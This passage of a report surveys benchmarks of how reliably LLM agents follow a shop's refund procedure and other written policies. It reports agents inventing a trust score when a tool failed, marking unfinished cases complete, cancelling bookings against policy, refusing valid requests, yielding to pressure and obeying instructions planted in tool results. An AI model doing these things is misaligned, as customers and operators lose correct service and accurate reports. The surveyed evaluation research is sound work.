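The share of correct flags also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant runs. If 78% of runs contain a violation, as in the expert's sample from Yu and colleagues, about 97% of the flags are correct. If only 1% do, 10,000 runs produce 90 correct flags and 990 false ones, and the shop would estimate its error rate at 10.8%. Such a judge is useful for finding faults in an agent that often breaks the procedure, but it can't show that a reliable one meets a tolerance of one in 1,000.

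Code should therefore grade as much of the refund procedure as it can. The final records alone show whether the money went to the original card and whether a reason was recorded. Fixed rules applied to the trace can cover the identity check, the order lookup, the refund window and the approval. The judge then grades only whether the customer consented and whether the recorded reason fits the complaint. For consent, code can first check that the agent stated the amount and that the customer replied before the refund call, so the judge only has to decide whether the reply meant yes.

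### Deriving checks with a constraint solver

Fixed rules have a weakness of their own: someone has to write them, and may leave one out. Seven steps are manageable by hand, but a manual of 16,000 words is not. MANTRA has a language model write the checks and then looks for mistakes with a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical formulas or proves that none exist. It works as follows:

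1. Software splits the manual into sections, a model links the sections that refer to each other, and the software picks a connected group.
2. The model invents a concrete scenario from that group, such as a $240 refund on day 12, and writes a set of checks, C, for it.
3. Separately, the model writes a world model, W. This lists the facts that can change and, for each tool, what must be true before a call (its preconditions) and what becomes true afterwards (its postconditions). The refund tool's precondition might be that a supervisor has approved any amount above $200.
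4. The solver searches all traces of up to 16 tool calls for disagreements between C and W.

It searches in two directions. The forward search looks for a trace that satisfies

C ∧ W_other ∧ W_post ∧ ¬W_pre

where W_pre and W_post are the preconditions and postconditions of the tools that the checks mention, and W_other covers the remaining tools. Such a trace passes every check but breaks a precondition. If the model forgot to write a check for approval, the solver would return a trace that verifies the customer, finds the order and pays. Either the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict.

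The backward search takes each check c_j in turn and looks for a trace that satisfies

W ∧ (all checks except c_j) ∧ ¬c_j

The world model allows this trace and only c_j rejects it, so c_j may be too strict. An LLM judge decides whether c_j or the world model is wrong and proposes a correction. The solver then tries again, and the process repeats for up to five rounds. People can review whatever remains unresolved.

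Anand and colleagues generated 703 scenarios in six domains and kept 285. Grading an agent on these scenarios requires no language model, and the results show where the agent went wrong. Across six models, 76% of the 10,895 failed checks involved a required or preceding call that the agent never made or made with the wrong arguments.

The solver can prove that the checks and the world model agree within 16 calls, but it cannot prove that either matches the manual. The same model, GPT-5.4, wrote both, so if it wrote "$2,000" instead of "$200" in both, the solver would not detect the error. The researchers inspected every automatically validated case and found no such shared errors. A larger limitation for customer service is that the checks cover only tool calls, so they cannot test for consent or spoken disclosures.

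### Faults in the test itself

A test case can contradict the procedure it is supposed to test. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, used LLM judges to grade the test cases themselves. In low-scoring airline cases written by language models, they found invented steps, missing requests for information, missing confirmations, wrong compensation and forbidden actions. In one case, the customer only wanted to cancel a booking, but the expected behaviour was to begin a modification and ask for a payment method, so an agent that followed the airline's policy would have failed.

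They also measured coverage, the share of policy items that at least three tasks tempt the agent to break. On the 50 hand-written airline tasks of τ³-bench, a corrected successor to τ-bench, coverage was 31% according to one judge and 46% according to another. An agent could therefore score well there even if few tasks tempted it to break more than half of the policy items. These measures are rough, since the judges' scores had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.67 with those of one human annotator on 50 tasks. The shop can still copy the idea by counting how many cases give the agent a reason to skip each of the shop's seven steps.

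Ambiguous clauses are harder to find because nobody has made an obvious mistake. Step 4 does not specify whether the $200 includes delivery. If a customer returns a $190 lamp that cost $15 to deliver, an agent that skips the approval passes or fails depending on how the author of the check read the step. *Beyond Task Completion* describes benchmark tasks with a similar fault, in which one check accepted a legitimate way of resolving the request and another penalised it.

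Before scoring any agent, the shop can have two people grade the same sample of traces using only the written procedure. Any clause they disagree on needs rewriting. If they agree with each other but the judge gives a different grade, as happened to Mishra and colleagues, the fault is in the judge.

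## What current models achieve with the procedure in the prompt

By default, the system prompt contains the whole procedure, no other software tracks the steps, and a refund call goes to the payment system without any check. Many published scores for customer-service agents come from this arrangement, so they measure how well agents perform before a company adds safeguards. The scores range from under 10% to over 99% because both the models and the tests differ.

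### How τ-bench works

τ-bench is a widely used test of how well models follow a procedure in the prompt. The agent gets a written policy, a set of tools and a database, while another language model plays the customer. Airline customers want to book, change or cancel flights, and retail customers want to change or return orders. A later version added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to talk them through fixing a mobile phone.

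OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers' models, continuously runs the airline tasks of *τ-bench*. Each task comes with a reference list of tool calls. When the conversation ends, software runs those calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left. It then searches the agent's messages for any text the customer should have received, such as a total. A run passes only if both checks succeed.

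In one task, a customer wants to downgrade five business-class reservations and asks how much this will save. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, changed all five correctly but told the customer the savings were $14,965 instead of $23,553, so the run failed. In another task, a customer asks to cancel a basic economy booking that is more than 24 hours old and has no insurance, which the policy forbids. GPT-4o mini refused in one run and passed. In another run, it cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund.

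The refusal passed because the database was unchanged. The grading did not cover what the agent told the customer, so an agent that refused every request would also have passed. This is one reason even weak models score well above zero. τ-bench scores also include false passes because the grading checks outcomes, and *Beyond Task Completion* found false passes in at least a quarter of the runs graded as successful.

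Early scores were low. Gupta recounts that in 2024 an agent could pass 60% of τ-bench tasks on one attempt but only 25% when it had to succeed on every one of several attempts. A year later, Claude Opus 4 passed 44% of the original airline tasks and GPT-4.1 passed 36%, according to Princeton HAL's public scoreboard, *TAU-bench Airline*.

### The newest scores

In *J-tau* (October 2026), Yano, Hirako and colleagues adapted the three domains for Japan, repaired faulty tasks and ran 18 models three times on each task. These are the average success rates of eight of the models.

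| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3% | 81.6% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.3% | 85.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.3% | 77.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 70.0% | 49.1% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.0% | 6.7% | 33.6% |

GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B come close to Claude Fable 5, and a company can download both and run them on its own servers.

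Claude Fable 5 failed two of its 342 telecom runs, for a score of 99.4%. Even if those runs were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.8% at 95% confidence, and the runs cover only 114 different tasks. So the best score in the table is compatible with a failure rate many times higher than the one in 1,000 that the shop tolerates for late refunds.

OpenRouter has tested newer models on the English airline tasks. In its results from early December 2026, GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, led with 80.0%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 79.2% and Gemini 4 Argon with 78.7%. The top 50 entries are within about six points of each other, and a single model's score often varies by two or three points between runs, so the order of the leaders means little.

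Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 11 points lower on this test than its predecessor did on the Japanese one. This doesn't show that it is worse, because the tests differ in language, tasks and the model that plays the customer. A company can use these scores to compare models only when they were tested in the same set-up.

Some of the remaining failures are not the agent's fault. Yano and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol assign a cause to every failed run by GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. Of GLM-5.2's 63 failed retail runs, GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 36 to the simulated customer, 23 to the agent and 4 to the test. If these attributions are right, GLM-5.2 caused a failure in 4.7% of airline runs, 6.7% of retail runs and 1.2% of telecom runs, and Qwen3.5-397B in 13.3%, 8.5% and 3.2%. These rates are much lower than the headline scores suggest, but at most of them an agent would still mishandle hundreds of cases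 in 10,000, not counting any runs that wrongly passed.

Scores also vary by language. On the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1% in English and 85.4% in Japanese, while GLM-5.2 scored 94.3% in English and 91.1% in Japanese. Part of the gap may come from the simulated customer, which seems to follow its instructions less faithfully in Japanese. A business whose customers speak several languages should still test the agent in each one.

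### Faulty tasks and a generous scoring rule

For years, no model could have scored 100% on τ-bench by following its policy, because some of the tasks were faulty. Rabanser and colleagues report that a 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a second scoreboard, uses only the other 26 and describes the errors in the 24 it excludes. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required an action that the policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight the customer has no right to cancel. Some tasks were ambiguous, and some asked for changes to flights on dates that had already passed.

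The benchmark's maintainers have since revised it, but Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still invalid. In one kind, a customer has several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent passes only if it happens to pick the card in the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27.8% of runs on the six faulty airline tasks in English and 77.8% on the repaired Japanese versions.

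They also found a flaw in the scoring. When a model returned an empty response or a badly formed tool call, τ-bench treated this as a technical fault outside the model. It retried up to three times and, if the error persisted, left the run out of the average. The smallest Qwen model in the table, Qwen3.5-4B, ended 75 of its 150 English airline runs with an empty response. Under this rule, its published score would have been 93.3% (70 passes in the remaining 75 runs). Counting the empty responses as failures would have given 46.7%. The corrected rule, which counts every such error against the model, gave 28.7%, presumably because it also removed the retries.

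The same correction cut this model's score from 85.3% to 50.9% in retail and from 98.7% to 52.0% in telecom. Strong models rarely return empty responses, so their scores changed by only a few points. A company considering a small model to save money should check how a benchmark handles empty responses, because a customer who gets no answer won't see that as a technical fault outside the model.

The corrected benchmark may still be unfair to some models. Its prompt, which the researchers kept from the original, includes an instruction to produce output in JSON, a structured text format. In Japanese, Kimi-K3 sometimes sent the customer JSON instead of a sentence, and each such run counted as a failure. Its retail score was 82.5% in English and 49.1% in Japanese, and this one instruction may have lowered the Japanese score substantially.

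OpenRouter's text check has a similar weakness. If the answer key contains "23553" and the agent tells the customer that the saving is $23,552.50, the run fails.

### When the agent has to find the rules

The refund procedure fits easily into a prompt, but a bank's rules may not. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds a banking domain to τ-bench whose rules fill 698 documents, or about 195,000 tokens. The agent has to search them during the conversation. It starts with 14 tools and can use 51 others only after finding their names in the documents. Tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

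In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Given the card's recent transactions, the rules for that type of card require the agent to cancel it instead. An agent that freezes the card gets this wrong, even though every tool call it makes is valid.

GPT-5.2 did best, passing 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt. No model exceeded 13.4% on pass^4, the chance that all four attempts succeed. To measure the effect of searching, the researchers also gave the agents the documents they needed, which restores the default arrangement. The best score, by Claude Opus 4.5, was still only 39.7%. Most of the difficulty was therefore in applying the rules, which often depended on one another and on the current state of the accounts. Some models also settled on an early guess about what the customer wanted when they should have asked.

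Scores have roughly doubled since then. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of this test, the top models in late 2026 were Qwen3.8 Max with 51.3%, Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The best models can now do nearly all the telecom tasks but only about half of the banking ones, so a high score on the older domains may not carry over to a company with a long manual.

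### Industrial procedures and interrupted cases

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) has 1,811 tasks based on procedures from ten industries, including aircraft inspection, patient registration and the classification of dangerous goods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the procedures and human experts checked them. To imitate real company documents, the researchers added irrelevant background and outdated alternatives to some procedures, and unnecessary tools to others.

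The same model then acted as the agent. It completed 27% of tasks correctly when it called tools directly and 48% when it used ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each call. Success varied widely between procedures. The ReAct agent completed 87% of aircraft inspections correctly, but only 3% of customer-service cases.

The traces show some of the errors. One procedure for moderating online content requires four tools in a fixed order, including one that calculates how far to trust a user. When that tool failed, the agent sometimes made up a score between 0 and 100 and carried on. In another procedure, the agent had 25 tools for tasks that needed five, and it called at least one unnecessary tool in every run.

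The overall percentages are less trustworthy than these examples. Experts rated patient registration as the least complex procedure, yet both agents scored 0% on it, and the ReAct agent marked every case as complete. Faulty tools or a faulty answer key could explain this result as easily as the model could. The paper also gives identical ReAct results for two unrelated procedures, and its ten ReAct success rates, weighted by the number of tasks, average 41%, not 48%. The model dates from 2024, so the figures don't describe what companies can buy now.

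*SOP-Maze* (2025) is a narrower test, with 397 tasks from 23 business scenarios. Each prompt contains an objective, the full procedure, the user's input and the required answer format, and software grades the answer against a schema. The tasks test whether a model reaches the right conclusion from a complicated procedure, but not whether it carries out actions in the right order.

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) grades the actions themselves. Its benchmark, JourneyBench, represents each procedure as a graph of tasks, with conditions that determine which task comes next. It has 703 simulated conversations in online retail, loans and telecommunications. A conversation scores zero if the agent leaves out a tool call, adds one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score is the share of tool-call values that the agent got right. Run B would score zero for its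 missing approval, whereas it would pass τ-bench.

In some conversations, the researchers withheld information that the procedure needs or made a tool fail. The model should then stop before the steps that depend on the missing information or the failed tool. These are the scores with the whole procedure in one prompt, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Nothing goes wrong | A tool fails | Information is missing |
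|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did far worse when something went wrong, often because they went on to the next step anyway. All four models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher. The test design is still worth copying, because a shop that tested only cases where nothing goes wrong would have seen GPT-4o score 87% and missed the problem. For the refund procedure, the shop could add a case in which the supervisor never replies and one in which the order lookup returns an error.

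### Running the same case again

The scores so far don't measure whether an agent handles the same case the same way twice. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton did the fullest study of this, testing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which an assistant browses the web, reads files and runs code. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so the variation in those models did not come from sampling.

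An agent's outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. If the agent correctly pays a refund in three of five runs and denies it in the other two, p is 0.6 and the score for that task is 0.04. Four successes out of five would give 0.36. With so few runs, the measure slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its expected score is 0.2.

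Outcome consistency was modest for every model, including the newest. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways and so vary more in their approach. Agents tended to take similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order. Changing the order may be harmless in web research, but the refund procedure requires approval before payment.

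The researchers also combined consistency, robustness to disturbances and the accuracy of the agent's confidence in its own work into one reliability score. This score rose only slightly across models released over 24 months, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the fixed tools and clear rules of customer service may make consistent behaviour easier, which would benefit companies with written procedures, but they haven't tested this explanation.

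Requiring consistent success reversed the ranking of two models on CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants. GPT-5.2 passed 68% of the tasks on a single attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 67%. When all three attempts had to succeed, GPT-5.2 fell to 53% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 58%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all three attempts on 80% of ordinary tasks, but on only 46% of tasks with ambiguous requests.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents' tool use varies when they repeat a task. Six models each ran 19 office tasks, such as looking up contacts, scheduling meetings and sending emails, ten times at temperature 1, which gave 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input. The sequences of tools had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments that the agents gave to those tools were less consistent,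 with a similarity of 0.69 overall and 0.52 for deliberately vague requests.

When a model used much the same sequence of tools every time, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied more. Easy tasks would produce both stable sequences and correct runs, so this doesn't prove that stability causes success. Variation in the arguments showed no significant relation to correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that it is harmless. That is plausible when a model searches for "Alice" in one run and "alice" in the next, but it would be a dangerous assumption when a model handles refunds, because the arguments include the amount and the card.

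Yagubyan also found that 60% of differences between runs began in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps against a reference. A shop that did so would check the identity step and the order lookup, but it would miss the difference between Run A and Run B, which begins with the supervisor's approval at step 4.

### The same request in other words

Real customers word their requests differently from test cases. To measure the effect of wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times, keeping the meaning but using the abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments of someone typing in a hurry. They also made tools fail and changed the format of the data. Most models handled the failures and new formats well, but performance on the reworded tasks varied widely between models.

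Princeton HAL gives figures for 13 agents on the airline tasks. One agent kept only 74% of its original success rate after the rewording, while the others kept between 84% and 100%. The agent that kept 100% had passed only 32% of the original tasks, so a high ratio doesn't by itself show that an agent is accurate. The most accurate agent passed 83.1% of the original tasks and kept 93% of that rate.

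Gupta found an effect of similar size on simpler tasks. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% with altered ones. Some alterations went beyond wording, adding irrelevant details or having the user correct a mistake halfway through. There were only 20 tasks, and the model is old, so the exact drop is uncertain. But customers do all these things, so a test set of only short, tidy requests will overestimate how well the agent handles real requests.

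### Will more capable models be reliable anyway?

Until models are perfectly accurate, two models with equal accuracy can differ in whether their failures are predictable and in how they react to new wording, so reliability needs to be measured separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that gets everything right is necessarily consistent, but they note that current models are far from perfect accuracy. They add that this gap is likely to persist because researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

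If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency must be at least (2a − 1)². The best airline result on the Princeton scoreboard is 83.1%, which is compatible with any consistency from 0.44 to 1. Claude Fable 5's telecom score is 99.4%, so its consistency there must be at least 0.98. The objection is therefore almost right for tasks that a model has nearly mastered.

The reply about harder benchmarks also matters less to a company than to a researcher, because new tests don't change the seven steps of the refund procedure. Better models may eventually follow those steps nearly every time, but a shop can't infer this from the fact that models are improving in general. The Princeton study found large gains in accuracy but small gains in reliability, so the shop has to measure both.

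### Five kinds of failure

The failures in these studies mostly fall into five classes, each of which can occur in the refund procedure.

| Failure | Example | Do the final records reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check | Pays $240 without asking the supervisor | Only if the supervisor would have declined |
| Wrong branch | Pays a request from day 45 | Yes |
| Wrong amount | Pays $420 for a $240 order | Yes, unless the error is only in a message |
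| Yielding to the customer | Sends the money to a new card after a threat to complain | Yes, but not the cause |
| Wrong refusal | Turns away a valid request from day 12 | Yes, if the test includes such a case |

In JourneyBench, Balaji and colleagues found that agents often skipped checks, going ahead without required information or an earlier tool call. Sometimes the agent seems to have a good reason. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a caller who gives a booking reference without being asked, after which the agent skips the identity check. The caller is the account holder, so no harm follows, but anyone who guessed a reference could get in the same way.

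An agent takes the wrong branch when it performs a check and then acts against the result. GPT-4o mini did this when it looked up the basic economy booking, found that it was too old to cancel, and cancelled it anyway. The lost wallet case in the banking test can lead to the same mistake, because the customer asks for one action and the rules require another.

In the Princeton study, the most common violation on the airline tasks across all the models was a wrong amount, such as an excessive refund or an incorrect charge or credit. An LLM judge identified the violations, so the counts are approximate. Newer models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. On the scoreboard, the share of runs without any violation ranged from 67% to 99% across agents.

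Some wrong figures come from bad arithmetic, as with the five downgraded reservations, and others come from copying. In JourneyBench, an agent submitted a credit score of 700, the example in the tool's description, when the customer's score was 720. A check on the call's format would not catch this kind of error.

An agent yields to a customer when it makes an exception because of an emotional appeal, a false claim of authority or a threat to escalate. The final records don't show whether an agent yielded or misread the rule, and the two failures need different remedies. If the agent refunds a polite customer who asks on day 45, after the refund window has closed, it has probably misapplied the window. If it refuses the polite customer but refunds an angry one who makes the same request, the shop needs to test it with more customers who apply pressure.

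Wrong refusals are easy to overlook because they don't cost money or break a prohibition. In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer wants to remove one of two passengers from a booking, which the policy forbids. The correct solution is to downgrade both passengers to basic economy and refund $5,244, so an agent that only refuses the request fails the customer.

Other runs fail before the agent makes any decision. On one booking, the payments that GPT-4o mini proposed didn't add up to the ticket price. The tool rejected the call, and the agent repeated it dozens of times until the run reached its limit of 200 steps. An empty response is a similar failure. Both are bad for the customer, but ordinary software can detect them immediately and pass the case to staff.

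## Writing the procedure so that a model can follow it

When an agent breaks the refund procedure, the easiest thing to change is its wording. Companies usually write procedures for staff, who fill the gaps from experience. An employee knows which screen shows the order date, whether "the refund" includes delivery, and whom to ask when the supervisor is away. A model has only the prompt, the conversation and the tools. If the text leaves out a limit, an exception, the name of a tool or what to do when data is missing, the model has to guess, and may guess differently in the next case.

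### A rewriting experiment

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, measured how much filling such gaps affects performance. They rewrote the industrial procedures of SOP-Bench with the requirement words of RFC 2119, a 1997 document that defines these words for internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option. The new versions also named the tool and parameters for each step, gave exact thresholds and covered edge cases. For example, "Calculate the safety data sheet score" became an instruction to call `calculate_sds_label_score`.

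DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, then worked through tasks from 12 domains with each version in its system prompt.

| Procedure in the prompt | Correct | Correct, with at least half the expected tools called |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Original plus a list of tools | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Rewritten | 82.6% | 78.4% |

Appending a list of tools had almost no effect, and adding the requirement words alone had almost none either, though Schabert and Peters mention the second result only as an early one and give no figures. The gain seems to come from attaching each tool, limit and exception to the step that needs it.

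About four points of the 22-point gain came from answers that the model reached without running most of the procedure. The more explicit text apparently made the right answer easier to guess from the case data. In the domain on vetting business customers, DeepSeek reached 36 of its 73 correct answers with the rewritten procedure this way. The measure is also lenient because it ignores the order and arguments of the calls. Run B, which skipped only the supervisor's approval, would pass it.

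The experiment does not isolate the effect of wording, because the researchers also corrected wrong tool names and faulty branches that pilot runs had exposed in four domains. In the customer-service procedure, the check for escalating a case came before the check for whether it was already resolved, so the agent escalated too readily. Some of the 22 points may come from such repairs, which a company would want to make anyway. The pilots also used the same tasks as the final test, which may have inflated the result.

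Separate evidence supports replacing adjectives with numbers. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited two versions of a GPT-4o agent that helped people reflect. The version told to "avoid long responses" averaged 3.8 sentences per turn, and the version told to use at most two sentences averaged 2.3. Instructions about attitude worked less well. The agent was told not to validate people but did so in about a third of its turns, and telling it to challenge them had no effect.

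### Two refund clauses, before and after

Steps 3 and 4 of the refund procedure have the same gaps. Step 3 currently reads: "Check that the request falls inside the 30-day refund window." A version for a model could be:

> 3. You MUST call `lookup_order` and count the days from `purchase_date` to the customer's first message about the refund. If the count is 30 or less, go to step 4. If it is 31 or more, refuse the refund; you MUST NOT call `issue_refund`. If the lookup fails or `purchase_date` is empty, transfer the case to staff. You MUST NOT use a date supplied by the customer.

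Step 4 reads: "If the refund exceeds $200, obtain a supervisor's approval." This could become:

> 4. Add up everything the refund will return, including delivery and tax. If the total is $200.00 or less, go to step 5. If it is more, you MUST call `request_approval` with the order number and the total, and wait for the result. Only the result `approved` from this tool counts as approval. If the result is `declined`, tell the customer and do not refund. If there is no result after 10 minutes, transfer the case to staff.

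| Change | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Start and end of the count | Doubt about day 30, and about purchase date against delivery date |
| "Including delivery and tax" | Two readings of a $190 lamp with $15 delivery |
| Named tools and fields | Asking the customer for the date, or "approving" in a chat message |
| "Only the result `approved`" | Accepting "your colleague already said yes" |
| Instructions for errors and silence | Inventing a date, or paying because nobody objected |

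The drawback is that these changes turn two sentences into two paragraphs with several new conditions, and models follow long lists of rules and conditional rules less reliably.

### How many rules a prompt can hold

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word count, a required closing sentence or a forbidden word. Code checked each essay against its rules. These are the shares of essays that broke none:

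| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

The greater number of chances to fail explains only part of the drop. With 10 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 93.8% of the essays without a violation. If it had followed each of 40 rules just as reliably, and independently, that share would have been 0.938⁴, or 77%. The actual share was 24%, so the rules also interfered with each other.

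An essay has to satisfy all its rules in the same few paragraphs, while the steps of a refund come one after another. Eliav's figures therefore apply more directly to the rules on tone, length, privacy and language that companies add to the prompt alongside the procedure, because every message has to follow them. The figures don't show that a model would fail at a procedure of 40 steps.

The number of rules a model can follow also depends on how often they apply. In *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), GPT-4o mini replaced words in a text according to a list of rules. It could follow 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only about half as many at the highest density of words to replace. Models fail at some combinations of far fewer rules. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Claude 3.5 followed a line-length limit in code 97% of the time when that was the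 only rule, but 2% of the time when it had five others to follow as well.

Some rules are easy to follow because the model would have done the same without them. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, gave 12 models coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, and identified many of the models' habits by rerunning tasks with a rule removed. The models followed 72% to 86% of all rules, but 66% to 79% of those that went against their habits. An LLM judge did most of the grading, and a different judge agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample, so these percentages are uncertain. The gap is more certain, because it was larger on rules that code alone could grade, at 13 points instead of 6.

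The shop can copy this method by deleting one step at a time from a test prompt. If the agent still asks for consent without step 5, the wording of step 5 matters little. If it starts paying day-45 requests without step 3, the shop should word step 3 most carefully and test it most often.

### Rules that depend on conditions

Most of the refund procedure's difficulty comes from its conditional rules. In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications, with an average of 12 rules each. GPT-4o followed 58% of the plainly stated rules and 35% of the conditional ones. To find out why, they took conditional rules that models had broken, removed the conditions and tested the models again. In more than 30% of these cases, the model now complied, so it had probably misjudged whether the condition held. In the rest, it broke the rule even without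 the condition.

The models in that study are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *RuleTrek* (2026) tested 11 models on complex scenarios in six domains, including tax and cybersecurity. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 62% at finding which rules applied. It scored 60% at applying the rules, even when given a verified map of them and their dependencies. A refund is simpler than these scenarios, but the result suggests that models would make many errors even if they were given exactly the right rules.

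About a quarter of the instructions that Qi and colleagues collected contained rules about other rules, such as which of several to follow. Models did worst when they had to select one rule and ignore the rest. It is therefore safer to write out each case in full, with its own outcome, than to write a general rule followed by "unless step 6 applies". This makes the text longer, but that may be the smaller problem.

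### Length, position and format

Qi and colleagues found that models almost never perfectly followed instructions longer than 6,000 words. Longer instructions also contain more rules, so this does not show that length itself causes the failures.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a single trivial rule, that every new function in a program must begin with a marker comment. Over 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compliance did not detectably depend on whether the instruction file had 25 or 500 lines, where in the file the rule appeared, whether other files accompanied it, or whether another file contradicted the rule. The evidence for no effect is good for file length and contradiction but weaker for the rule's position and the presence of other files. The results might also differ for a harder rule.

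The amount of work the agent had already done did matter. Each additional function lowered the odds that the agent would include the marker by about 5.6% on average, and the first omission typically came at the fourth function. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, and it varied between tasks. If it also holds in customer service, a long conversation is more likely than a long prompt to make the model skip step 5.

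Real manuals are long, contain many rules and cover complicated work. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Code checked that the agent had done what the handbook required and nothing it forbade. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 36.2% of runs free of faults, and most other leading models stayed below 25%. Allowing one fault per run roughly doubled the leading models' scores, but that fault was often a missed approval or hold.

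Models also fail to find facts in extremely long texts. In a second experiment by Eliav, five models answered questions about an invented world almost perfectly when given up to 64,000 tokens of text. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of the questions correctly from plain text and 82% to 87% when the same facts were in other formats. The seven refund steps are far below this limit, but a bank's full rulebook can exceed it.

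No format was best for every model. With 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash's compliance rate was 11 to 15 percentage points lower when the rules were written as prose or a table than when they were written as plain lines. For the other four models, the format changed the rate by at most 2.5 points. A company should test formats on the model it uses, and test again when it changes models.

### When the customer gives different instructions

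Step 6 prohibits a refund to another card, but a customer may ask for one. Developers generally intend models to put the operator's instructions above the customer's, and the customer's above any text that a tool returns. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a model following this order must identify the relevant instructions, work out which one takes priority, and then produce a response that obeys it. It can fail at any of these points.

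*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on deliberately conflicting instructions. On average, the models followed the operator's rule over the user's request in 84.6% of cases, and the user's task over instructions planted in tool results in 69.6%. Overall scores varied widely by model, from 32.9% to 97.8%. When users challenged the operator's rules, models were worst at following restrictions on which tools they could call, and a ban on calling `issue_refund` is one of these. Most customers will not push this hard, so the shop's failure rate should be lower.

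There is only weak evidence that it helps to write "these rules outrank anything the customer says" in the prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a benchmark, IHEval, in which stating the order of priority helped little. McCauley and colleagues found that stronger warnings helped some models and not others. Of the eight models covered in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for some the source of the instruction made no difference, which may explain why no wording works for every model. Developers can also train models to follow the order of priority, but a company that only writes prompts cannot.

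The company does control where it puts a rule. When Huang and colleagues placed contradictory rules in different parts of a coding agent's input, the models tended to follow those in the system prompt, project files and user messages over those in tool descriptions. This was a small pilot with nine older models, but it is a reason not to state the $200 limit only in the description of the refund tool. Similarly, the 12 open models in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) broke rules more often when they came across them in their work environment than when the user stated the same rules. In most of these violations, the agent had read the rule and written it down first.

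### When one agent passes a case to another

Some companies divide the work among several agents. One checks the request, another summarises the case and a third issues the refund. The last agent may see only the summary. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a prohibition when one agent hands work to another. In one of their cases, a reviewer finds that a document needs a security approval before anyone can send it. The handover note still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality to complete later, and the next agent asks to send the document.

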